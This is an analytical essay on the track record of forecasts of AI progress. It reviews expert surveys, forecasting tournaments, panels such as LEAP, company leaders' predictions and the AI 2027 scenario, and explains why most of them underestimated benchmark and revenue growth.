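Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but two of its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters' predictions date from 2024, and on some questions the AI systems can see a prediction market's price and may copy it. *The copier line* finds that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price they were shown. Copying can't explain why many systems also rank above superforecasters on questions drawn from statistical series, which have no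 market price to copy.

Long-range panels often need conditional forecasts, such as what a technology will cost if a government doubles its research budget. In tests around late 2025, AI systems did markedly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) thought the systems were still behind superforecasters on conditional questions a year later.

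None of these contests tests forecasts over decades. ForecastBench, for example, adds a new system to its main leaderboard 50 days after the system submits its forecasts. Fast research should also help with long-range forecasts if there are similar cases to look up, but it can't find records of something that has never happened. Several AI systems may also amount to fewer independent experts than their number suggests, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

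Researchers can't avoid waiting for long-range forecasts to resolve by giving a current AI system Tetlock's questions from 1997, because its training data already includes what happened to Pakistan and Sudan. They could train a model only on text written before 1997, but it would have far less training data than the systems now competing with superforecasters.

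## Surveys that ask when AI will match humans

AI researchers are the obvious people to ask when AI will match humans, and they have offered dates since the field began. In 1950, Alan Turing expected that in about 50 years a computer would fool an average questioner in at least 30% of five-minute typed conversations. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a human can do.

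For their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would match humans. They reported that people most often put this 15 to 25 years ahead, and that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, noticed that the published spreadsheet didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the comparison in error, using a column that described how each person had arrived at a prediction.

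The claim about clustering is weaker than it sounds, because although over a third of the predictions fell in that ten-year band, most did not. People who volunteer a date may also expect AI sooner than those who don't. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander uses the name Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt, for a similar joke that AI is always 30 years away.

Asking the same question repeatedly is a better test of whether researchers always place human-level AI the same number of years away. In AI Impacts' surveys, the central estimate fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

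### The sample and the questions

Grace has led four of these surveys. For the first two, the organisers wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. For the third, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), they added four more venues and offered each respondent $50. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches each probability.

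| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Every task, 10% | Every task, 50% | Every occupation, 10% | Every occupation, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

More than 1,000 researchers answered a fourth survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in 2026.

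The "every task" columns are about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. They also asked respondents to consider only whether the machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them.

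The "every occupation" columns refer to the full automation of labour, when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Before answering, respondents estimate when machines could take over four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then name an occupation they expect to be among the last automated. The organisers assign most questions to respondents at random to keep the survey short. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations.

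### From three answers to one curve

Half of the respondents name the years by which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers, then average the probabilities from all the curves for each future year. The headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%.

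A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't match all three of a respondent's answers exactly. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows a case where the respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when Adamczewski replaced these curves with ones that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast barely changed.

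The method of averaging matters more. Grace and colleagues use the mean, which tends to give earlier dates than the median for low probabilities and later dates for high ones. The geometric mean of odds, a common alternative, fails here because many of the fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that they alone determine the result. Adamczewski chose the median but had very little confidence that it was an improvement.

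### Answers that depend on the wording

The raw answers from 2023 show how much depends on the form of the question. These are the median responses, before any curve fitting.

| Question | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within a given number of years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Every occupation | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

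Researchers asked for a year gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while those asked for a probability gave it only a 30% chance over the same period. After curve fitting, the first group's forecast reaches 50% in 17 years and the second group's in 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. This produces the headline date of 2047, which falls between the two groups' dates of about 2040 and 2057.

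The gap between the forecast dates for automating all tasks (HLMI) and all occupations is much larger, at 77 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could remain, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But the organisers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views on average.

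Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science continues undisrupted. Thinking about surgeons and truck drivers first may make full automation seem harder. The word "occupation" may also make people think of physical work, or of how slowly employers would replace their staff, although the instructions exclude the latter. These explanations are all plausible, but the survey wasn't designed to distinguish between them.

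In the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier for tasks (HLMI) and 48 years earlier for occupations. The HLMI date had moved by only one year over the previous six years. AI Impacts reports that researchers also expected machines to be able to take over the researchers' own jobs about 25 years sooner.

The organisers used the same mixture of wordings both times, so framing can't explain this shift. The wider sample doesn't seem to explain it either, since authors from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else in 2023. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers came to expect AI sooner than of the dates they expect. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved earlier by only one year on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. This change was smaller partly because most of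 those tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away to begin with.

### What a median year measures

The framing effects make it doubtful that most researchers have a settled view of when AI will match humans. If they did, they would give roughly the same forecast whether they were asked for a year or a probability. The survey behind a headline such as "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" may therefore not have measured a belief that researchers actually hold.

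Most respondents probably hadn't thought much about the date. Only 7.6% of those in the 2023 survey said they had given it "a great deal" of thought, and the typical respondent finished the whole survey in about 16 minutes. They received the same $50 whatever they answered, whereas tournament forecasters have a reason to be accurate. Alexander compares the result to a 2010 opinion poll in which support for letting gay people serve in the US military depended on whether the question said "gays" or "homosexuals". People without a firm opinion make one up when asked, and small cues can influence it.

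Surveying more people doesn't remove bias caused by a question's wording, because averaging can't remove an error that the answers share. Combining different wordings helps only if their biases happen to cancel.

Adamczewski's reanalysis shows how much the result depends on the analyst's choices. He pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, took the median, and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is 26 years later than the one usually reported from the same survey. He also found that reports about the survey mention the date for tasks far more often than the later date for occupations.

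He advises reporting the 20% and 80% dates rather than a single median year. The extent of disagreement among researchers is also worth reporting. In his analysis, the middle half of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. They don't seem to realise how far apart they are. When Grace and colleagues asked people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

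Grace and colleagues found that neither time in the field nor number of citations significantly affected the dates researchers gave. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia, however, expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 11 years earlier than the rest. The gap may reflect a difference in what they know, but it could equally reflect local opinion.

### The organisers' case

Critics of the surveys often object to the sample, but the organisers have good answers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they wrote to every author they could reach instead of picking experts themselves. They described the topic only vaguely in the invitation, so that strong opinions would have less influence on who responded. The response rate of 15% is low in absolute terms but above the roughly 10% that is normal for a survey of this size. A comparable survey of AI researchers had a response rate of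 4%.

About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end of the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. The organisers also looked up samples of people who had and hadn't replied. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as researchers in general, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The low response from industry is a drawback because people at the leading companies see new systems first. But most of the characteristics checked had little connection with respondents' forecasts.

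A careful sample makes the framing effects harder to dismiss, because the gap between 17 and 34 years can't come from one form of the question attracting more unusual respondents than the other. AI Impacts accepts that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. It argues that governments deciding whether to regulate AI or speed it up rely on some forecast anyway. The guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge.

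This is a fair defence of asking researchers, but it sets a low standard. The surveys are useful to a minister who would otherwise assume that human-level AI is centuries away, but they are little help in choosing between a plan for 2040 and one for 2060, because the wording of the question alone can move the answer by 20 years.

### Milestones that have come due

Nobody can yet score the forecasts of HLMI, but the surveys also asked about 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Alexander checked these in June 2023, with judges helping to decide what AI had achieved. He concluded that the experts surveyed in 2016 had got the pace of progress about right, with six milestones arriving early and six late. AI beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds was the only milestone they had been 90% sure of that did not happen on time.

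His own table gives a slightly different count. Here "late" includes milestones that were overdue in June 2023 because AI still hadn't reached them.

| Survey | Early | On time | Late | Not yet due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 2022 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 23 |

One of the eight late milestones, sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into groups, was only half a year late. If it counts as on time, seven were late.

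The numbers of early and late milestones are close partly because Alexander did the scoring in 2023. All six early milestones had a median date of 2026, so they could be counted by then only if they were early. Nine others with the same date couldn't be late yet. Of the nine milestones that the 2016 panel had expected before 2023, eight were late and one was on time, so the panel was too optimistic about the near term. It was also too pessimistic about at least six of the 15 milestones it placed ten years away.

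The errors also varied by subject. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence points out that AI progressed more slowly in games and robotics than the 2016 experts expected, and faster in language and programming. An average across all 32 milestones doesn't show this difference, which would matter a great deal to someone planning for the automation of office work.

Some of the milestones counted as late may not be forecasting errors. The surveys asked when a task would be feasible, which Grace and colleagues define as when a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to, but Alexander scored whether anyone had done it. If no well-funded laboratory made a serious attempt at Angry Birds, the forecast could have been right even though the human champions were still unbeaten. Correcting for this would make the 2016 experts look less optimistic.

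The 2022 experts did much worse. By June 2023, AI had reached nine of the 32 milestones, eight of them before the date by which the experts gave them a 10% chance of being reached. With well-calibrated forecasts, about three of the 32 would be expected to arrive that early. The eight weren't independent, though, since ChatGPT alone accounted for five. All nine came earlier than the experts expected, but this is uninformative because the earliest date they expected for any milestone was 2024.

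ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and reached five milestones that the experts had expected to take between four and ten years. AI had already reached three others when the survey took place. For example, an AI beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but the experts predicted this would happen in 2027. Some of them may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already achieved, and so read the question as a harder one, but that doesn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones ChatGPT reached after the survey.

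Alexander's two tables also disagree about two milestones, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video. He marks both as achieved when scoring the 2016 survey but as still open when scoring the 2022 one. If AI had achieved them, 11 milestones instead of nine came earlier than the 2022 experts predicted. If it hadn't, four instead of six came earlier than the 2016 experts predicted, which makes those experts look more optimistic.

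He suspects that experts partly choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, whatever the current date. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical milestone's forecast date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if experts had kept giving the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. The frequency of round numbers also supports his suspicion. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years away. If he is right, the 2016 panel owed some of its success to luck, because its usual round numbers happened to fit the progress of the next few years.

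The experts were no better at predicting the order of events. Across the milestones in the 2022 survey, the correlation between the expected and actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still hadn't done so a year later.

### The forecast for unsolved mathematics

The longest forecast that can now be checked is about mathematics. The surveys asked when an AI, given a list of famous unsolved problems, could solve one without further human help. The list includes the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. In 2023 the combined forecast was 27 years, or about 2050, the longest for any of the specific tasks.

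In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-found, computer-checked proof that solves one of the Millennium problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The median forecast for this milestone in the December 2024 survey was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The experts had expected to wait about 30 years, but the proof came in less than two. By the surveys' definition of feasibility, the milestone was reached up to a year before that.

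A researcher who gave a median date of 2054 could also have put a 10% chance on 2030, so one surprise is limited evidence about the whole distribution. But the forecast date was about four years later in the second survey than in the first, and it should have moved closer if researchers had anticipated the breakthrough. Different samples or calculations may account for some of that change.

The wording may have misled them. An AI needed to solve only one problem on the list, so the forecast should have depended on whichever problem was easiest for a machine. Someone who pictured a typical Millennium problem, or the hardest one, would have given too late a date. Managers make the reverse mistake with parallel tasks, where a project has to wait for the slowest. The wording can explain only part of the error, though, because by October 2026 AI had also solved hundreds of other important open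 problems.

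## AI forecasts whose outcomes are now known

Few forecasts in the surveys of AI researchers have reached their target dates, and even those are hard to interpret because of how the questions were worded. Other organisers have since asked more precise questions, often with deadlines only a year or two away. Most people who answered them expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The outcomes known so far all came within about three years of the forecast, so they are only indirect evidence about how well people forecast ten or more years ahead.

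### Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 172 questions on subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to Williams, who wrote up part of the results with the institute, 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The institute found some of the experts through organisations that work on threats to human survival, so the experts were not a typical sample of their fields. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams to compare their reasoning and try to persuade each other.

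By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred. Three are scores that language models reached on standard tests, and the fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

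| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecaster who gives many events a 2.3% chance should see about one in 43 of them happen, so a single surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting. Here all four outcomes surprised both groups in the same direction. But all four happened because language models improved quickly, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. The olympiad question could resolve this early only because AI won a gold medal, so scoring it now may exaggerate how much the forecasters underestimated AI progress overall.

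Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much (0.32 million tonnes) and the experts 60 times as much (0.60 million).

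The experts therefore expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Different experts answered the two sets of questions, so this isn't a trait of particular people. Still, the AI questions alone aren't enough to conclude that experts understand technology better. Experts may just tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast.

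Across all 38 questions, the two groups tied. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The two groups both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score was at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

Individual participants did not beat either of two mechanical baselines, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Tetlock's political experts had also been less accurate than similar formulas. The baselines did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That was perhaps enough to beat "no change", but there was no evidence that the median beat the trend baseline.

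The groups ranked in the opposite order in an earlier series of AI forecasting contests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, asked professional forecasters in 2021 to predict scores on MATH and MMLU, and ran a follow-up in 2022. The forecasters underestimated progress both times, and AI experts underestimated it even more. So both groups have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, but it isn't clear that either consistently underestimates it more.

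The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose forecasts for the rest of the century to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about long-run threats, especially from AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Short-run accuracy didn't settle the disagreement either, because its correlations with participants' estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

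A correlation near zero could mean that skill at forecasting over three years is unrelated to skill at forecasting over 80 years, or that 38 questions, only a few of them about AI, measure skill too roughly to reveal a link. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

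### One-year forecasts from people who follow AI closely

The tournament's participants may have underestimated AI progress because many of them didn't follow AI closely. A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI trends, offers some evidence on this. The website recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and social media, to predict what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results.

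Of the respondents, 73% said they had some academic or professional experience with AI, though most of those had five years or less. The group's other answers suggest it was especially likely to overestimate AI progress. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in the surveys by Grace and colleagues, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

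| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

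The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it first used an outcome of 66.3%, and the corrected figure shows that the forecast was about 13 points too low. The forecasters were also too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code that the AI starts with, and 1 matches human experts.

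The group's forecasts were much more accurate than assuming no change. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average, while the starting scores would have missed by 30, which gives a skill score of about 0.67. "No change" was hard to beat in the 2022 tournament, but it is a weak baseline for AI benchmarks because their scores rarely stay the same for a year. Comparing the forecasts with a trend would have been a harder test.

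Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A year of benchmark results is therefore little evidence of which group is right about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive.

The biggest error was about revenue. The median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but they had $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the question, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew almost fivefold in a year, whereas Epoch AI thinks many respondents expected it to double or triple, which would have given at most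 $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure.

The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance to an increase for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The average Brier loss is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge the respondents. Many had argued that models would struggle to invent new chemical or biological threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they failed to anticipate that models would give useful help to people with only basic training, which was enough for a high rating.

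### A panel overtaken by events

The Forecasting Research Institute intended its next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to capture the views of people whom governments might consult. LEAP began in June 2025 and surveys its members every month. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

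The panel avoids several weaknesses of the large researcher surveys. Its questions have detailed resolution rules, and its members often give a range as well as a median. They also write down their reasons, and in the first three rounds the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. Because the panel surveys the same people repeatedly, researchers can see who changes their mind, although not everyone answers every round. *Wave 2* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the second round, covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

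This careful design didn't prevent large errors. The table compares the median expert's forecasts with what has happened since.

| Question | Median expert forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
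| AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps to | 60% chance by 2040 | OpenAI published an AI-found, computer-checked proof in September 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast was for a date about five years away, but AI passed the forecast score in little more than one year. Only 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and even their forecasts were years too late. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reported the FrontierMath outcome. Todd had forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025.

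The evidence for the coding result is weaker. In late 2025, panellists forecast scores on a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed, the level the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. A reader pointed out in a comment on that post that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and three different problems between them. Todd gives an even higher score of 53% for the end of 2025. The forecast was clearly too low, but a few lucky answers could change the score a lot.

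The third question uses the task time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task. When the panel answered in April and May 2026, the figure for 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. This was above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

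The Millennium forecast is harder to judge. The median expert gave an AI solution by 2040 a 60% chance, and OpenAI published its computer-checked proof about a year later. If we spread the 60% evenly over the 15 years or so to the end of 2040, it implies only about a 4% chance in the first year, when the proof came. Todd's forecast of 7% by December 2027 was no better. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving the event more than an 81% chance by 2040 and another quarter giving it less than 30%.

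These four questions make the panel's error look larger than it is, because by 2026 we can know that a forecast for 2030 was too low but not that it was too high. Even so, results should rarely reach a well-calibrated median forecast for five years ahead within the first year, and they did reach the experts' median for FrontierMath that soon.

The panel has also answered questions about fixed dates that have now passed, which avoids this bias. According to Todd, most members expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. However, Murphy and colleagues report that they showed respondents a starting figure of 2% of work hours, which its source later revised to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%.

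Superforecasters appear to have adjusted their forecasts more than experts did. In both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels and the experts' by 0.20. By the second survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2028, while the median expert expected this in 2030.

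### Company leaders and the *AI 2027* scenario

The heads of AI companies have long predicted faster progress than almost anyone on these panels. Murphy and colleagues summarise their forecasts as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Many people discount these forecasts because the executives are raising money to build such AI and so have an interest in predicting it.

Todd's October 2026 comparison covers the previous 18 months and finds that the discount was usually too large. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that a good rule would have been to assume that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough in mathematics.

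The experts' FrontierMath forecast was wrong by several years, and by a factor of about five. Taking three times as long as promised is a smaller error, amounting to a year, but it still matters to anyone planning a budget.

Some of the leaders' best-known predictions failed. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*, estimated that in September AI wrote about 40% of the code generated and 20% to 25% of the code put to use. Mowshowitz had doubted the forecast when Amodei made it, and later argued that the models of the time weren't ready and that even tools that are ready don't spread that quickly.

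The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a harsher assessment of prominent forecasters in general. Only one of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026 came true, the one about an olympiad gold medal. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions chosen because they attracted attention are a poor sample. The verdict on Altman also depends on what counts as joining the workforce, since programmers were already giving AI agents substantial jobs in 2025.

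A larger forecast from the leaders can soon be checked. Anthropic has predicted that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called this very unlikely, but gave AI at least that capable a better than even chance of arriving within ten years.

In April 2025, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The scenario is easier to score than a speech because it gives figures for many of its steps. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group compared those figures with events and expressed the result as a pace, where 1 means that events matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

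Their overall figure was about 0.65. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year instead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions held up, including that AI agents for everyday errands would struggle to find users while coding agents began to change programmers' work.

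The figure of 0.65 depends on how the authors combined their results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as expected, so a plain average of all 15 gives 0.75 and the median is 0.84. The authors averaged over categories instead because they considered computing power less informative. This choice made their own scenario look worse, so it is unlikely to be self-serving. At a pace of 0.65, the scenario's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

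Events later caught up somewhat with the scenario. Todd cites a 2026 estimate from the project that they had moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which makes *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts in the comparison. It even underestimated revenue, with the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. The scenario described what its authors considered the single most likely course of events, which was earlier than their median, so scoring it as a median forecast is a little unfair to them.

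Todd isn't a neutral judge. In March 2025 Todd had argued that artificial general intelligence could well arrive by 2030, and a finding that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress supports that argument. But the comparison includes Todd's own errors, most of which were also underestimates. A bigger reservation is that the comparison covers a period of unusually fast progress. Forecasters who expect the most change will look most accurate after such a period, as the optimists did after wind costs fell, but would look least accurate after a stall.

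### Where forecasters expected too much or got it right

Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4% a year earlier. Some of those who gave much higher numbers had expected job losses to alarm the public.

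Most forecasters in Todd's comparison correctly expected that AI would not have large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026. Todd had also correctly predicted that most of the economy would carry on much as normal. A forecast of no change would have scored about as well, but this outcome was not obvious to everyone, as company leaders were then predicting that whole classes of jobs would disappear.

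An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found much the same division in an earlier forecasting tournament with cash prizes. Participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

This fits the older record, in which futurists were better at judging what technology would be able to do than how it would change society. AI revenue is an exception. It depends on people paying for the technology, yet forecasters underestimated it more than they underestimated progress on most benchmarks. Companies and individuals can apparently spend a great deal on AI before it affects employment or output statistics.

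The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades those from the previous year. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. The editors grade their own predictions, and the tally doesn't separate events that came late from those that came early, so it is evidence only that people who follow AI carefully are often wrong even about the year ahead.

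### Why forecasts of AI capabilities were too slow

Todd blames the slow forecasts partly on an expectation that the 2024 acceleration in AI progress would fade. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, and Todd often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one.

A small difference in growth rate matters a lot when growth compounds. Suppose a measure used to double every eight months but has recently doubled every four. Over the next 16 months, it will grow fourfold on the old trend and sixteenfold on the new one. A forecaster who compromises on a doubling time of six months will predict about 6.3-fold growth, less than half the growth that will occur if the new trend holds.

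The compromise was defensible, because trends estimated from a few observations are unreliable and unusual spells often end. Lafond and colleagues' tests on technology costs confirm the first point. Forecasters who expected such an end were wrong about AI in 2025 and 2026, but the same caution would have improved the forecasts for hydrogen.

Misreading benchmark curves was another cause. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, steep in the middle and flat near 100%. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. One way to see this is to convert each score into odds and suppose that the odds double at regular intervals. Starting from 2%, the scores are then:

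2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84%, 91%

Someone who extends a straight line through the first two scores, adding two points each time, will predict a final score of 20%, but the curve reaches 91%. Most of the visible progress comes after a long period in which the benchmark looks almost impossible.

Forecasters who know about the curve still need judgement to choose a starting point, as FrontierMath shows. The best score was 2% just before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, 24% just after, and about 40% a year later. If we start just before o3 and assume that the odds of a correct answer kept growing at that year's average rate, the score by September 2026 should have been about 90%, close to the actual 94%. If we start a few days later, just after o3, the same method gives only about 54%.

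The curve can also lead people to forecast too high. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey reasoned that scores on SWE-bench Verified were on the steep part and would soon reach their ceiling of around 90%. Scores stopped at 81%, and Epoch AI could not find a convincing reason why.

Some respondents whose Cybench forecasts were too low had noted that the tasks were hard but had not looked at how quickly scores were rising. Others expected AI companies not to publicise high scores, because skill at hacking competitions would attract scrutiny. For the revenue and work questions, the organisers supplied out-of-date starting figures, and the default cost in the 2015 wind survey may also have been out of date. Organisers can easily prevent this by checking the figures just before a survey opens.

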